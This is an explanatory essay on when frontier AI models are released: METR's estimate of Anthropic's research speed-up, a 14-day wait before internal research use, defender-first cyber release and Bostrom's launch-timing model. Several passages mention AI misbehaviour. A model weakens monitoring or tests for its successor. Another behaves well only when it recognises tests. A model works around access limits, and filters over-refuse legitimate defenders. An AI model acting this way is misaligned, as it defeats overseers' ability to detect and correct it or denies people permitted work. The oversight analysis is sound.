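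Misuse is the most obvious reason to disagree with Lifland. He thinks that delaying the first models with a real risk of catastrophic misuse would probably reduce that risk in the short term. He finds the effect over roughly one to five years unclear, because public release also reveals the risks and lets more people build defences. He tentatively expects delay to be harmful in the long run, since the worst weapons may come from technologies that a future superintelligence invents. He judged the catastrophic risk from models like Claude Mythos to be quite low, and would have released Mythos soon after training instead of holding it back for months. He wrote this before OpenAI decided that Astra had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity, so his judgement about Mythos doesn't necessarily apply to later models.

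He also considers a policy of never letting the public have the most advanced models, so that defenders always have better ones than attackers. This might be the best protection against misuse for some years. But it would be expensive, and if it ever broke down, the public would face a sudden jump in capability without time to prepare.

Lifland thinks the biggest drawback of public release may be that it helps rival researchers. They can use the model in their own work or train their models on its answers, so stronger AI arrives sooner and the leading company's advantage shrinks. He guesses the benefits of release outweigh this drawback, and suggests that developers could block requests for help with frontier AI research. But this would also block some of the outside safety research he hopes release will encourage, because the two kinds of research use many of the same methods.

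Finally, delaying public release might lead companies to also delay internal use or development. Lifland finds this very possible and asks anyone who supports public delays for this reason to say so openly. The effect is plausible when the delay is for tests that could reveal a dangerous fault, since a company that found one would have reason to stop its own staff from using the model. It is much less plausible when the delay is for improving misuse filters, which don't make the model safer for research.

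### Would a limited release teach outsiders as much?

A developer could compromise by giving the model only to selected safety researchers, policymakers and businesses, so that outsiders could examine it without making it available to attackers. Lifland accepts that this would provide some of the benefits of public release, but guesses that it would miss most of them. He thinks full release reveals more about what a model can do and makes society much more aware of it.

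He is probably right about public awareness and the concentration of power. A hundred researchers bound by confidentiality can't warn a country about something they aren't allowed to describe, and a model that only a few large firms can use doesn't spread power very widely. But full release wouldn't put the public on equal terms with the developer either. The AI policy commentator Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that AI companies can run their models with vastly more computing power than their customers can. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.)

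On some questions, a few outsiders with deep access can learn more than millions of users. Customers using Heron could not discover whether it was manipulating its developer's safety research or how much it was speeding up work on the next model, because answering those questions requires internal records and conversations with staff. METR had both when it studied Anthropic in autumn 2026, but it neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

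### How METR measured Anthropic's pace

The more each model helps to build the next, the more Lifland's argument matters. The most detailed outside evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models.

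Anthropic combines many benchmark results into one score for each model, using its own version of an index designed by the research group Epoch AI. METR compared how quickly these scores rose before and after October 2025. It could place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones by using the date when most employees got access to them. Scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

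That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how difficulty is distributed across tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers gave an estimate of 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that 1.9 could overstate the change because the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check and Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

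Most of METR's team concluded, from the index and other evidence, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The cause was harder to work out. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not responsible. It thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Another researcher said staff used to leave some ideas untested because setting up a single experiment could take a day or two of programming. With AI's help, they now test many more.

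Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a reasonable concern, particularly for anyone who thinks AI development is already too fast. But the removals also show the limits of restricted access, because METR learned a great deal that it couldn't pass on.

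### Do METR and Anthropic disagree?

Before METR reported, Anthropic had said in its August risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, it had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi. A factor of two matters because Anthropic has set itself a threshold there, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. By the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

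METR and Anthropic were partly measuring different things. METR's doubling is the total change in pace, while Anthropic's threshold covers only the part caused by AI. If the pace has doubled, AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, and the different causes simply add together, then AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate, just below the threshold. If the pace has actually tripled, the same 80% share means AI alone would have raised it to 2.6 times the old rate, well above the threshold.

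The August report covered models that existed on 15 July, while METR's October estimate included newer ones that Anthropic hadn't released. Infobae reports that METR gave this as the reason its figure was higher than the 1.7 in the system card for another Anthropic model, Haiku 5.5.

Still, the difference was partly in presentation. METR read a private version of the August report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. From numbers in the same document, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was therefore a defensible best guess, but the public couldn't tell from it how close the estimate was to two or how uncertain it was.

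METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra took her colleagues' findings to mean that the threshold had been crossed by the autumn.

Figures for individual productivity are much higher, as the table shows, but they answer different questions.

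| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| About 12 times | How much faster staff thought the best internal model made their own work, in informal polls in October 2026 |
| 8 times | Code that a typical Anthropic engineer merged per day in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2024 |
| 1.9 times | Growth in benchmark scores since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
| About 2 times | METR's overall judgement of how fast Anthropic's models were improving in October 2026, compared with the earlier rate |

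Anthropic says the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a July note on Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) suggested that AI-written code may be wordier than human code, or that staff may be writing programs they would not have bothered with before. METR (2026) also separated speed from value in a May survey, because people can finish many more tasks without doing much more that matters.

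Even if AI really makes employees 12 times faster at their own work, the company may not become much faster. Suppose half the time on a project is spent waiting for training runs, and AI makes the other half 12 times faster. The project then takes about 54% as long, so it is only about 1.8 times faster.

METR's findings support Lifland's premise that a model kept inside a company can help the company build its successor sooner. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* also reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, all of which Rodriguez describes as better than any the public had seen. But Lifland's most alarming scenario requires AI that conducts research by itself, and Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly helped people with their work. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would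 soon play a larger role.

### A wait before a model helps to build its successor

At the end of November Anthropic announced that it would restrict this use of its models and delay training its next one by at least six weeks. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that work on security, alignment and safety is exempt once Anthropic has cleared the model for internal use. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says Anthropic could lengthen it. He also wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days for new frontier models with significantly greater capabilities.

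The 14-day wait would slow research very little, because staff can keep using the previous model. Suppose Heron makes research twice as fast as it would be without AI, and its predecessor makes it 1.8 times as fast. In 14 days, the company would do the equivalent of 28 days of research without AI if it used Heron, and about 25 if it used the older model. Once it started using Heron, it could make up the difference in about a day and a half. A 90-day wait would set the company back about nine days.

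The rule delays the company much more if the new model is a large advance. If Heron could do research at ten times the unaided pace, a 90-day wait would set the company back by about 74 days. The rule therefore slows development only a little when a new model is slightly better at research, and most when a model might begin to build its successors largely by itself. That is sensible for a precaution, but it also gives a company the strongest reason to evade the rule when it matters most.

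A longer wait could also keep a model out of its immediate successor's development. Anthropic's three internal models finished training within about four months of each other, so a wait of 60 to 90 days could last until the next model had finished training. A misaligned Heron would then have little chance to shape that model's goals, though it could still influence later models if nobody had noticed the problem by then.

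### What could researchers learn in that time?

Fourteen days is enough to run existing tests, set up decoy targets and watch the model do ordinary work. These checks might reveal a fault like the one OpenAI found in its long-running model, which worked around limits on its access. But fourteen days is too short for much of the outside work done so far. The METR staff member who attacked Anthropic's monitoring needed three weeks, and Apollo's assessment at OpenAI takes six people four months. METR's study of Anthropic's pace took 78 days, which would fit within the longest wait Amodei proposes but not the shortest. These studies examined companies and their safeguards as well as models, so evaluators could do part of the work before a new model exists.

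More time doesn't guarantee an answer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's difficulty in keeping up, even with public models. A model that recognises tests and behaves well in them could pass after 90 days as easily as after 14. The wait is most useful if researchers decide beforehand which results would lead them to extend it. Anthropic has promised to hold the model back from one kind of research for a fixed time, which is weaker than promising to hold it back until it passes particular tests.

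The exemption for safety work is useful because it gives alignment researchers the best model first, and their work is a good way to discover its faults. But a misaligned model given this work could do serious damage by quietly weakening the monitoring system or the tests its successor must pass. Researchers could reduce that risk by letting the new model propose changes to safeguards but not make them, and by having people and older models check its proposals.

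Safety research is also hard to separate from capability research. A method that makes Heron better at following complicated instructions might make it both safer and more useful, and a tool for finding errors in its reasoning could help train a more capable successor. A company under pressure from rivals could therefore classify much of its ordinary research as safety work without obviously lying.

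### Who could check?

Tech Trenches, a technology blog, objects that outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic keeps to the 14-day wait. Amodei suggests in his essay that an evaluator could judge whether a project counts as safety work. But the blog points out that he doesn't say there that anyone will check the wait, record which jobs use the new model or publish the record. Amodei also writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

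The company could keep such a record. METR received data on how much Anthropic spent running AI agents over time and on when most employees got access to each model. An evaluator with similar access could compare the date training ended with a log of every job that used the model, then ask researchers about a sample of the jobs marked as safety work. The evaluator could publish the number of violations without revealing research secrets.

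This would depend on how much the company was willing to show. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, but thezvi writes that neither has fully done so, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. Anthropic also declined a few of METR's requests for information it considered too sensitive. A law could require access and punish false records, which a voluntary experiment can't do.

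Even with a complete log, the company would still decide when the clock starts. Anthropic's staff used Mythos widely while they were still developing it, and Heron's developer could do the same for weeks before declaring the model's training finished. It could also decide that Heron was too small an advance for the rule to apply. The rule would be harder to avoid if the clock started when a model first exceeded its predecessor on agreed tests, even during training, but someone outside the company would have to run those tests.

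## When should defenders get a model before everyone else?

Keeping Heron out of research on its successor doesn't stop outside users from misusing it. If Heron can find and exploit flaws in software, a public launch gives a hospital's security staff and the criminals targeting the hospital that ability on the same day. Defender-first release gives the security staff a head start on finding and repairing flaws. Whether the head start is worth the delay to everyone else depends mainly on how long repairs take and how soon attackers could get a similar model elsewhere.

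### Why equal access can favour attackers

Suppose a criminal and a software company learn of a flaw in the company's software on the same day. The criminal needs 10 days to write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in. The company needs 10 days to write a repair, then 20 more to test it and get customers to install it. Customers are therefore exposed for 20 days, from day 10 to day 30.

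Now suppose Heron makes the writing ten times faster for both sides but doesn't speed up testing or installation. The criminal needs 1 day and the company needs 21. Each has saved 9 days, so customers are still exposed for 20. If the company gets Heron 20 days before the criminal, both finish on day 21 and customers are no longer exposed.

| Who has Heron | Attack ready | Repair installed | Days exposed |
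|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Day 10 | Day 30 | 20 |
| Both, from day 0 | Day 1 | Day 21 | 20 |
| Company 20 days first; criminal can't exploit the flaw without Heron | Day 21 | Day 21 | 0 |
| Company 20 days first; criminal starts on day 0 with older tools | Day 10 | Day 21 | 11 |

The last row shows that a head start gives full protection only against flaws that attackers couldn't exploit without the new model. Equal access could also be worse than the second row suggests, because Heron might find thousands of flaws at once while the number of people who test and install repairs stays the same.

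Publishing a patch can also help attackers, who can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program. This used to take days or weeks and now takes hours, according to *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026). Defenders' head start therefore has to last until most users have installed the patch.

The software industry already gives defenders a different kind of head start. People who discover a flaw usually tell only the software's maker and wait about 90 days before publishing it. This works badly if many attackers can use AI to discover the same flaw, so Landolt and colleagues look instead at when developers release the AI.

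### A game with three players

Landolt and colleagues treat a release as a game between an AI developer, a defender and an attacker. The developer moves first and can release a new model to both sides at once, give it to the defender up to 48 weeks early, or withhold it from both. The defender and the attacker then compete, each taking one action a week.

In Landolt and colleagues' model, the defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a repair, which users install over about nine weeks. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or turn a published repair into one. Once it has an exploit, the attacker can strike every week, but does less damage as more users install the repair. The developer wants to keep the defender's losses low, but loses a fixed amount for each week it withholds the model from the attacker. The researchers solve the contest backwards from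 the final week for every possible delay, then choose the delay that is best for the developer.

This requires the chance that each step succeeds in a given week, which nobody has measured. To estimate it, they adapted the Delphi method, a way of combining experts' estimates, by replacing the experts with GPT-5.1. They prompted it to play five roles, such as malware analyst and compliance officer, and gave it benchmark results and other evidence about five AI models. The table shows the average estimates for the last two models, both made by Anthropic.

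| Step | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw (either side) | 22% | 31% |
| Write an exploit | 14% | 26% |
| Turn a published repair into an exploit | 17% | 29% |
| Write a repair | 24% | 31% |
| Test a repair | 29% | 37% |

A step with a 25% chance of success each week takes four weeks on average, so these figures give a rough timetable for a single flaw. If both sides use Opus 4.6, the attacker is ready after about 12 weeks and the defender ships a repair after 13. If both switch to Mythos, the attacker is ready after 7 weeks and the defender after 10, so the attacker's lead grows from one week to three. If only the defender has Mythos, the repair ships after 10 weeks and the attack is ready after 12.

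The full game shows the same pattern. When both sides switch from GPT-4o, the weakest of the five models, to Mythos at the same time, the defender's losses barely change, but the measure of attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34. Giving the defender a 24-week head start with Mythos brings that measure back to 0.27 and cuts the defender's losses by about a quarter.

Landolt and colleagues tested how far this depends on the estimates by drawing 150 random sets of success rates around the averages for each of four successive model upgrades. Early access for defenders was the developer's best choice in 80% to 95% of the draws, with the highest share for the upgrade from Opus 4.6 to Mythos.

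These percentages describe the game, not the probability that early access is right in practice. Five roles played by one language model probably share its mistakes, so the real uncertainty is likely wider than the spread of the draws. The cost of delay is also an assumption, although early access to Mythos remained the best choice at every cost Landolt and colleagues tried. The best length of early access is much less certain. It is typically 12 weeks when the game contains one flaw and 24 when it contains two, and they accept that their model isn't enough to recommend a precise duration.

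The game also assumes that the attacker stays exactly one model behind until the developer decides otherwise, and that a single defender represents everyone who needs protection.

### When attackers have other options

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) drops both assumptions. A state agency or criminal group may steal a model's weights, train a copy on its answers, buy access through an intermediary or download a comparable foreign model. A small hospital often can't do any of these. If well-resourced attackers find substitutes sooner than ordinary defenders do, withholding Heron delays the defenders more. Withholding does delay amateur attackers, who have few substitutes and would gain nearly all of Heron's abilities at once from a public release.

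For a head start to work, the chosen defenders must finish deploying their protection before attackers get a substitute and before the public release. Let d be the rate at which defenders deploy, so that d is 2 a year if deployment takes six months on average. Let a be the equivalent rate for attackers getting a substitute, and t the length of the head start in years. In Commey's model,

chance that protection comes in time = d ÷ (d + a) × (1 − e^(−(d + a)t)).

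If defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months, a one-year head start works about 11% of the time, and an unlimited head start works barely more often.

Even successful deployment protects only what the chosen defenders look after. In Commey's main example, a selected group has 48% of the defensive reach of a full release, because the defenders left out work on other programs, in other languages and under other countries' laws.

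Commey compares giving defenders a head start, then releasing open weights with safeguards, with three alternatives. In the main example, the head start narrowly beats releasing the same weights immediately. The results are more divided across 2,048 combinations of assumptions.

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|
| Immediate open weights with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Head start for defenders, then open weights with safeguards | 31.3% |
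| Permanently controlled access | 18.3% |
| Immediate open weights with few restrictions | 6.8% |

The head start does much worse in Commey's model than in Landolt and colleagues' game, but the two sets of percentages aren't directly comparable. Commey assigns separate benefits to wide access, such as privacy and local control, and none of these inputs comes from measured data. Commey's percentages also vary a lot with the range of assumptions, with permanent control best in 7.7% of cases under a narrow range and 32.3% under a wide one. A developer can't work out how long to wait from either model, but Commey's does show that the developer would need to find out how fast defenders deploy and how soon attackers catch up.

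### What Project Glasswing found and repaired

The largest trial so far of giving defenders early access used Claude Mythos Preview. Lifland notes in AI Futures Notes that Anthropic's staff started using a first version on 24 February 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that selected organisations would get the model to secure their own software and the open-source programs that others depend on. They included eleven outside launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations. Many had already been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

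According to a progress report published on 22 May, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. But the report did not give the total number of flaws the partners had repaired.

When Anthropic published results from its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, it had reported 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain the projects, and they had repaired 75. The average repair took two weeks. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities in 680 projects, and knew of repairs for 629, or about 12%.

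This figure probably understates the progress. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, many of the reports were recent, and 3,225 went out without an independent check, so some may describe flaws that don't exist. But a repair counts as soon as a maintainer releases it, even if few people have installed it.

Glasswing supports the main assumption of the repair example, that finding flaws has become much faster than fixing them. It also shows that a head start helps some defenders more than others. Companies that repair their own code can make good use of it. Anthropic's business customers fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already on sale. A volunteer who receives forty reports at once may gain little from the same head start, and funding more maintainers would help more than a longer delay.

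We can't tell how many attacks Glasswing prevented, because nobody knows what attackers would have done with Mythos. Attackers may also have had some access to it. Tech Trenches writes that an unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it.

### How long did the head start last, and what did it cost?

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Later that month it released a model of the same class to the public as Claude Fable 5, with filters on cybersecurity, biology and frontier AI research, though a US government directive soon interrupted access. The first partners therefore had access to a model of this class roughly two to three months before the public did, and the June group had it less than a month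 before.

The filters extended the head start, because a public user who asked Fable for help with an attack was supposed to get the weaker Opus 4.8 instead. They also caught harmless requests. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi estimates that they triggered on about 5% of ordinary queries. He thinks this was a reasonable trade-off, since the practical alternative was to give the public no access to Fable.

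Amodei says Anthropic had planned to release Mythos in February but spent four more months on safeguards, according to the Russian news report *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026). In an October post on X quoted by Tech Trenches, he wrote that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic has not given a monetary figure for the loss, and outsiders can't check how large the lead was.

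The restriction also benefited Anthropic. Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic’s new AI model?* (2026) points out that the company gains from being known for building something so powerful, and that it would charge participants five times the price of Opus once their free credits ran out. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* asks whether talk of danger hid a shortage of computing power. If Anthropic couldn't have served the model to everyone in February, it gave up less by waiting than Amodei suggests. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, is more dismissive, and observes in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that the model stopped being too dangerous to release after two months and some added guardrails. But the stated purpose of waiting was to allow time for those guardrails and for repairs, so the later release doesn't show that the original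 warning was false.

### Holding back one ability instead of the whole model

OpenAI instead began releasing GPT-6 Astra widely in September, but held back its most advanced cyber abilities. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the public version reviews code for flaws and writes fixes, but refuses to create a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that a flaw is real. The small group of testers with access to the full abilities includes the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, Fortune (2026) reports, though OpenAI declined to name most of the testers.

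OpenAI plans to widen access through Daybreak, its programme for security staff. According to UC Today's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow*, the Daybreak Blue tier covers most defensive work, such as analysing malware and checking fixes. Daybreak Red is for specialists who test defences by attacking them with permission.

This approach lets people use Astra for medicine or accounting without waiting for others to repair software. Anthropic withheld Mythos even from these users. But attackers can try to trick a public model into using its restricted ability, which they can't do with a model they can't access. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra failed to refuse about one such request in twelve.

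Refusals also slow honest defenders. A programmer often needs a working exploit to confirm that a flaw exists and that the repair stops it, so a model that refuses to write one lengthens testing, which is already the slow part. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models before OpenAI offered vetted defenders a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol in August.

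The two companies' approaches have since become more similar. On 6 October Anthropic replaced its single list of partners with three tiers of access for qualifying security professionals, and moved Glasswing's members into one of them.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Defenders' head start ends when attackers can get the same abilities without the developer's permission, most easily by downloading an open-weight model. Commey reports that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the leading open-weight models performed about as well at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In AISI's tests between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

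If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, counting from 7 April, an equivalent of Mythos would appear between early August and early November 2026. This range is rough because the lag estimate comes from one evaluator, and the evidence on long, multi-step attacks covers only a handful of simulations. Mythos may also have been a larger advance than usual, which would make it harder to match. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

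Closed rivals can catch up sooner than open-weight ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed a 32-step simulated attack in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. But a closed rival ends defenders' head start only over attackers who can get past its safeguards. Anyone with enough computing power can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, though many people lack that power. The developer of Kimi K3, a very large Chinese open-weight model, recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips.

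AISI's estimate also gives a sense of how long a head start is worth having. Suppose attackers need five and a half months on average to get a substitute, the middle of AISI's range, and chosen defenders need just under five months to deploy, as in Commey's main example. By Commey's formula, protection then arrives in time in about 42% of cases with a four-month head start. Extending the head start to a year raises that to only 53%, while keeping it at four months and halving the deployment time raises the figure to 63%.

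The formula somewhat understates the benefit of short head starts, because it assumes that attackers are as likely to get a substitute in the first month as in any other. If no attacker got one within the four months, the figure would be 57% without any faster deployment. But a head start much longer than six months is hard to justify while the lag stays this short, because by then the best-equipped attackers may have a similar model and most defenders still wouldn't.

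### Why biological misuse may be different

Lifland suggests in AI Futures Notes that biology probably favours attackers more than cybersecurity does, but that developers can refuse dangerous biological requests with less harm to defenders. Both points seem plausible. Software companies can send a repair to millions of computers overnight, but a vaccine has to be tested in trials, manufactured and injected into millions of people. If the slow stage of the repair example took 300 days instead of 20, a head start of a few months would cover less than half of the delay.

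Refusals hinder defenders less in biology than in cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders in biology more often ask for different things. A security engineer and a criminal both need to find the flaw in a program. Most doctors and vaccine researchers don't need instructions for making a virus spread more easily, so a developer can withhold those instructions from the public indefinitely and supply them separately to the few laboratories that need them. Amodei says in the Russian report that Anthropic has already blocked suspected attempts to use its models to develop biological weapons.

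The separation is imperfect, though. thezvi found that Fable's filters sent a "sometimes comically" broad range of biological questions to the weaker model, and some of those questions must have come from people doing useful research. Refusals also stop working once somebody publishes the weights of a comparable model. Even then, a head start might help defenders detect outbreaks and stockpile treatments, but they would need it years in advance.

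### Who gets left out?

Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but it had admitted only about 200 to Glasswing after the June expansion. For most of the organisations it added, it judged that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Giving them priority is sensible while access is scarce, and it also helps outsiders who use the same software. For example, a school outside Glasswing is safer if its browser has 271 fewer flaws. But the school still has to install the update, and nobody has used Mythos to check the software it commissioned.

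OpenAI had chosen wider access earlier in the year. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* reports that, a week after Glasswing began, OpenAI offered a version of GPT-5.4 for defensive work to thousands of verified defenders. Giving more people access protects more systems, but it also makes a leak or misuse more likely. OpenAI could accept more of that risk because the model was less powerful than Mythos.

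Choosing who gets early access also affects competition. Big Technology asks who benefits most when access goes to a handful of companies that already dominate the industry. A large security firm with Mythos can find flaws that a smaller rival can't, and win the rival's customers. A developer may also be tempted to choose profitable customers over the organisations that most need protection. OpenAI, for example, regards sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune.

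Governments are a harder case because they both defend and attack. Mint notes that the United States has long hoarded software flaws to exploit against its adversaries, including some in American software used abroad. An agency that got a powerful model early could use it to find more flaws and keep them secret, leaving everyone else exposed. A developer could require participants to report the flaws they find, but might struggle to enforce that against its own government.

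Safety filters hinder some defenders only in an emergency. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, its staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. As Commey recounts, commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands, and the team finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on its own machines. Hugging Face recommended that others keep such a model ready. Commey suggests that providers could also verify emergency responders in advance and relax the filters for a single case, with a record of everything the responders do.

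Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run work like Glasswing. That body could choose participants without also selling to them, and publish its criteria so that a hospital or a foreign water company could apply. It could also make a longer head start conditional on results, as Commey recommends, by checking how many repairs participants have tested and installed.

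## How much delay is a reduction in catastrophic risk worth?

A head start of a few months gives defenders time to repair software. A much longer delay could give researchers time to make AI itself safer, but it would also postpone any cures that a more capable AI might find, and people would die in the meantime. Some researchers have tried to weigh the added safety against those deaths in a single calculation. They are considering superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, so their answers are usually in years rather than weeks.

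### Surgery or Russian roulette?

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as critics sometimes do. The patient might die during surgery, but without it the disease will soon kill her. Bostrom argues that humanity is in a similar position because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing.

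Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. An impersonal view would also count everyone who might live in the future, and he leaves that for later work.

His simplest model compares two life expectancies. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, they would live for another 1,400 years on average. Let x be the probability that launching it kills everyone immediately. A launch then raises life expectancy if

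(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97%.

The 97% figure comes from comparing launching superintelligence now with never launching it, so it is easy to misread. Someone who could launch it in ten years at a 5% risk would be foolish to launch it today at a 90% risk, although both are better than never by this measure. Bostrom goes on to build models that include waiting. He has also told critics that 97% is the point up to which a launch would lengthen the average life under these assumptions, and is not meant as an acceptable level of risk.

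### How long is it worth waiting?

Suppose a launch today would kill everyone with probability r₀, and safety work reduces that probability at a steady rate k. After t years the risk is

r(t) = r₀ × e^(−kt).

Meanwhile, other dangers kill people at a rate of m a year. The chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is e^(−mt) × (1 − r(t)), which is highest when the launch risk has fallen to

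r = m ÷ (k + m).

Above that level, another month of safety work removes more danger than the month adds. Below it, waiting does more harm than good.

The numbers in this example are only illustrative, since nobody knows the true ones. The risk starts at 20% and k is 0.25, so the risk falls by about 22% a year. A person with a 2.5% annual chance of dying, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 40 more years, does best if the launch happens after about 3 years, when the risk has fallen to 9%. For humanity as a whole, m is the annual chance of extinction from other causes. If m is 0.1%, humanity does best if the launch happens after about 16 years, when the risk has fallen to 0.4%.

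| Years waited | Risk at launch | One person's chance of surviving the wait and the launch | Humanity's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 9% | 84% | 90% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 77% | 97% |
| 16 | 0.4% | 67% | 98% |

Waiting 10 years instead of 3 costs a typical person 7 percentage points and gains humanity 7. The calculation can't decide which matters more.

Bostrom credits Binder (2021) with a minimal model of humanity's version of the problem. The model balances "state" risk, the danger of remaining in a vulnerable world, against "transition" risk, the one-off danger of the launch. It is best to launch when the yearly percentage gain in the chance of success has fallen to the yearly background risk, the same rule as above. Under this rule, a government might launch sooner than is best for humanity. If it feared a 1% annual chance of its own destruction, it would accept a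 launch risk of almost 4% in this example, about ten times the best level for humanity.

The 3-year answer for individuals depends heavily on the 2.5% annual death rate, which is an average over the rest of people's lives. The current rate is much lower. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of the world's population. At that rate, the rule gives a wait of nearly eight years, though the true answer would be slightly shorter because people get older while they wait. Bostrom also assumes a constant 2.5%, so his basic model makes a short delay look more than three times as deadly as it would be.

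### What makes the wait longer or shorter?

Bostrom's own formula also counts the years that people live before the launch. He would launch when the risk falls to (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + k), where m₀ is the death rate before a successful launch and m₁ is the rate after it. The table applies this formula to several starting risks.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
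|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14 years |
| 5% | None | 9 years | 18 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 20% | 3 years | 7 years | 9 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Both very fast and very slow safety work favour an early launch. Fast work soon makes the system fairly safe, while slow work reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths during the wait. A short wait in the table therefore doesn't mean that the launch is safe. If the risk starts at 50% and falls each year by 5% of its current level, the formula gives a wait of nine years, after which launching still has a 32% chance of killing everyone.

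Bostrom then adds a discount rate, which gives less weight to years of life further in the future. Most of the 1,400 years are very distant, so discounting reduces their total value but barely reduces the weight given to the danger of dying soon. In the illustration above, his formula gives a wait of 3.3 years without discounting and 3.7 years with a 3% rate.

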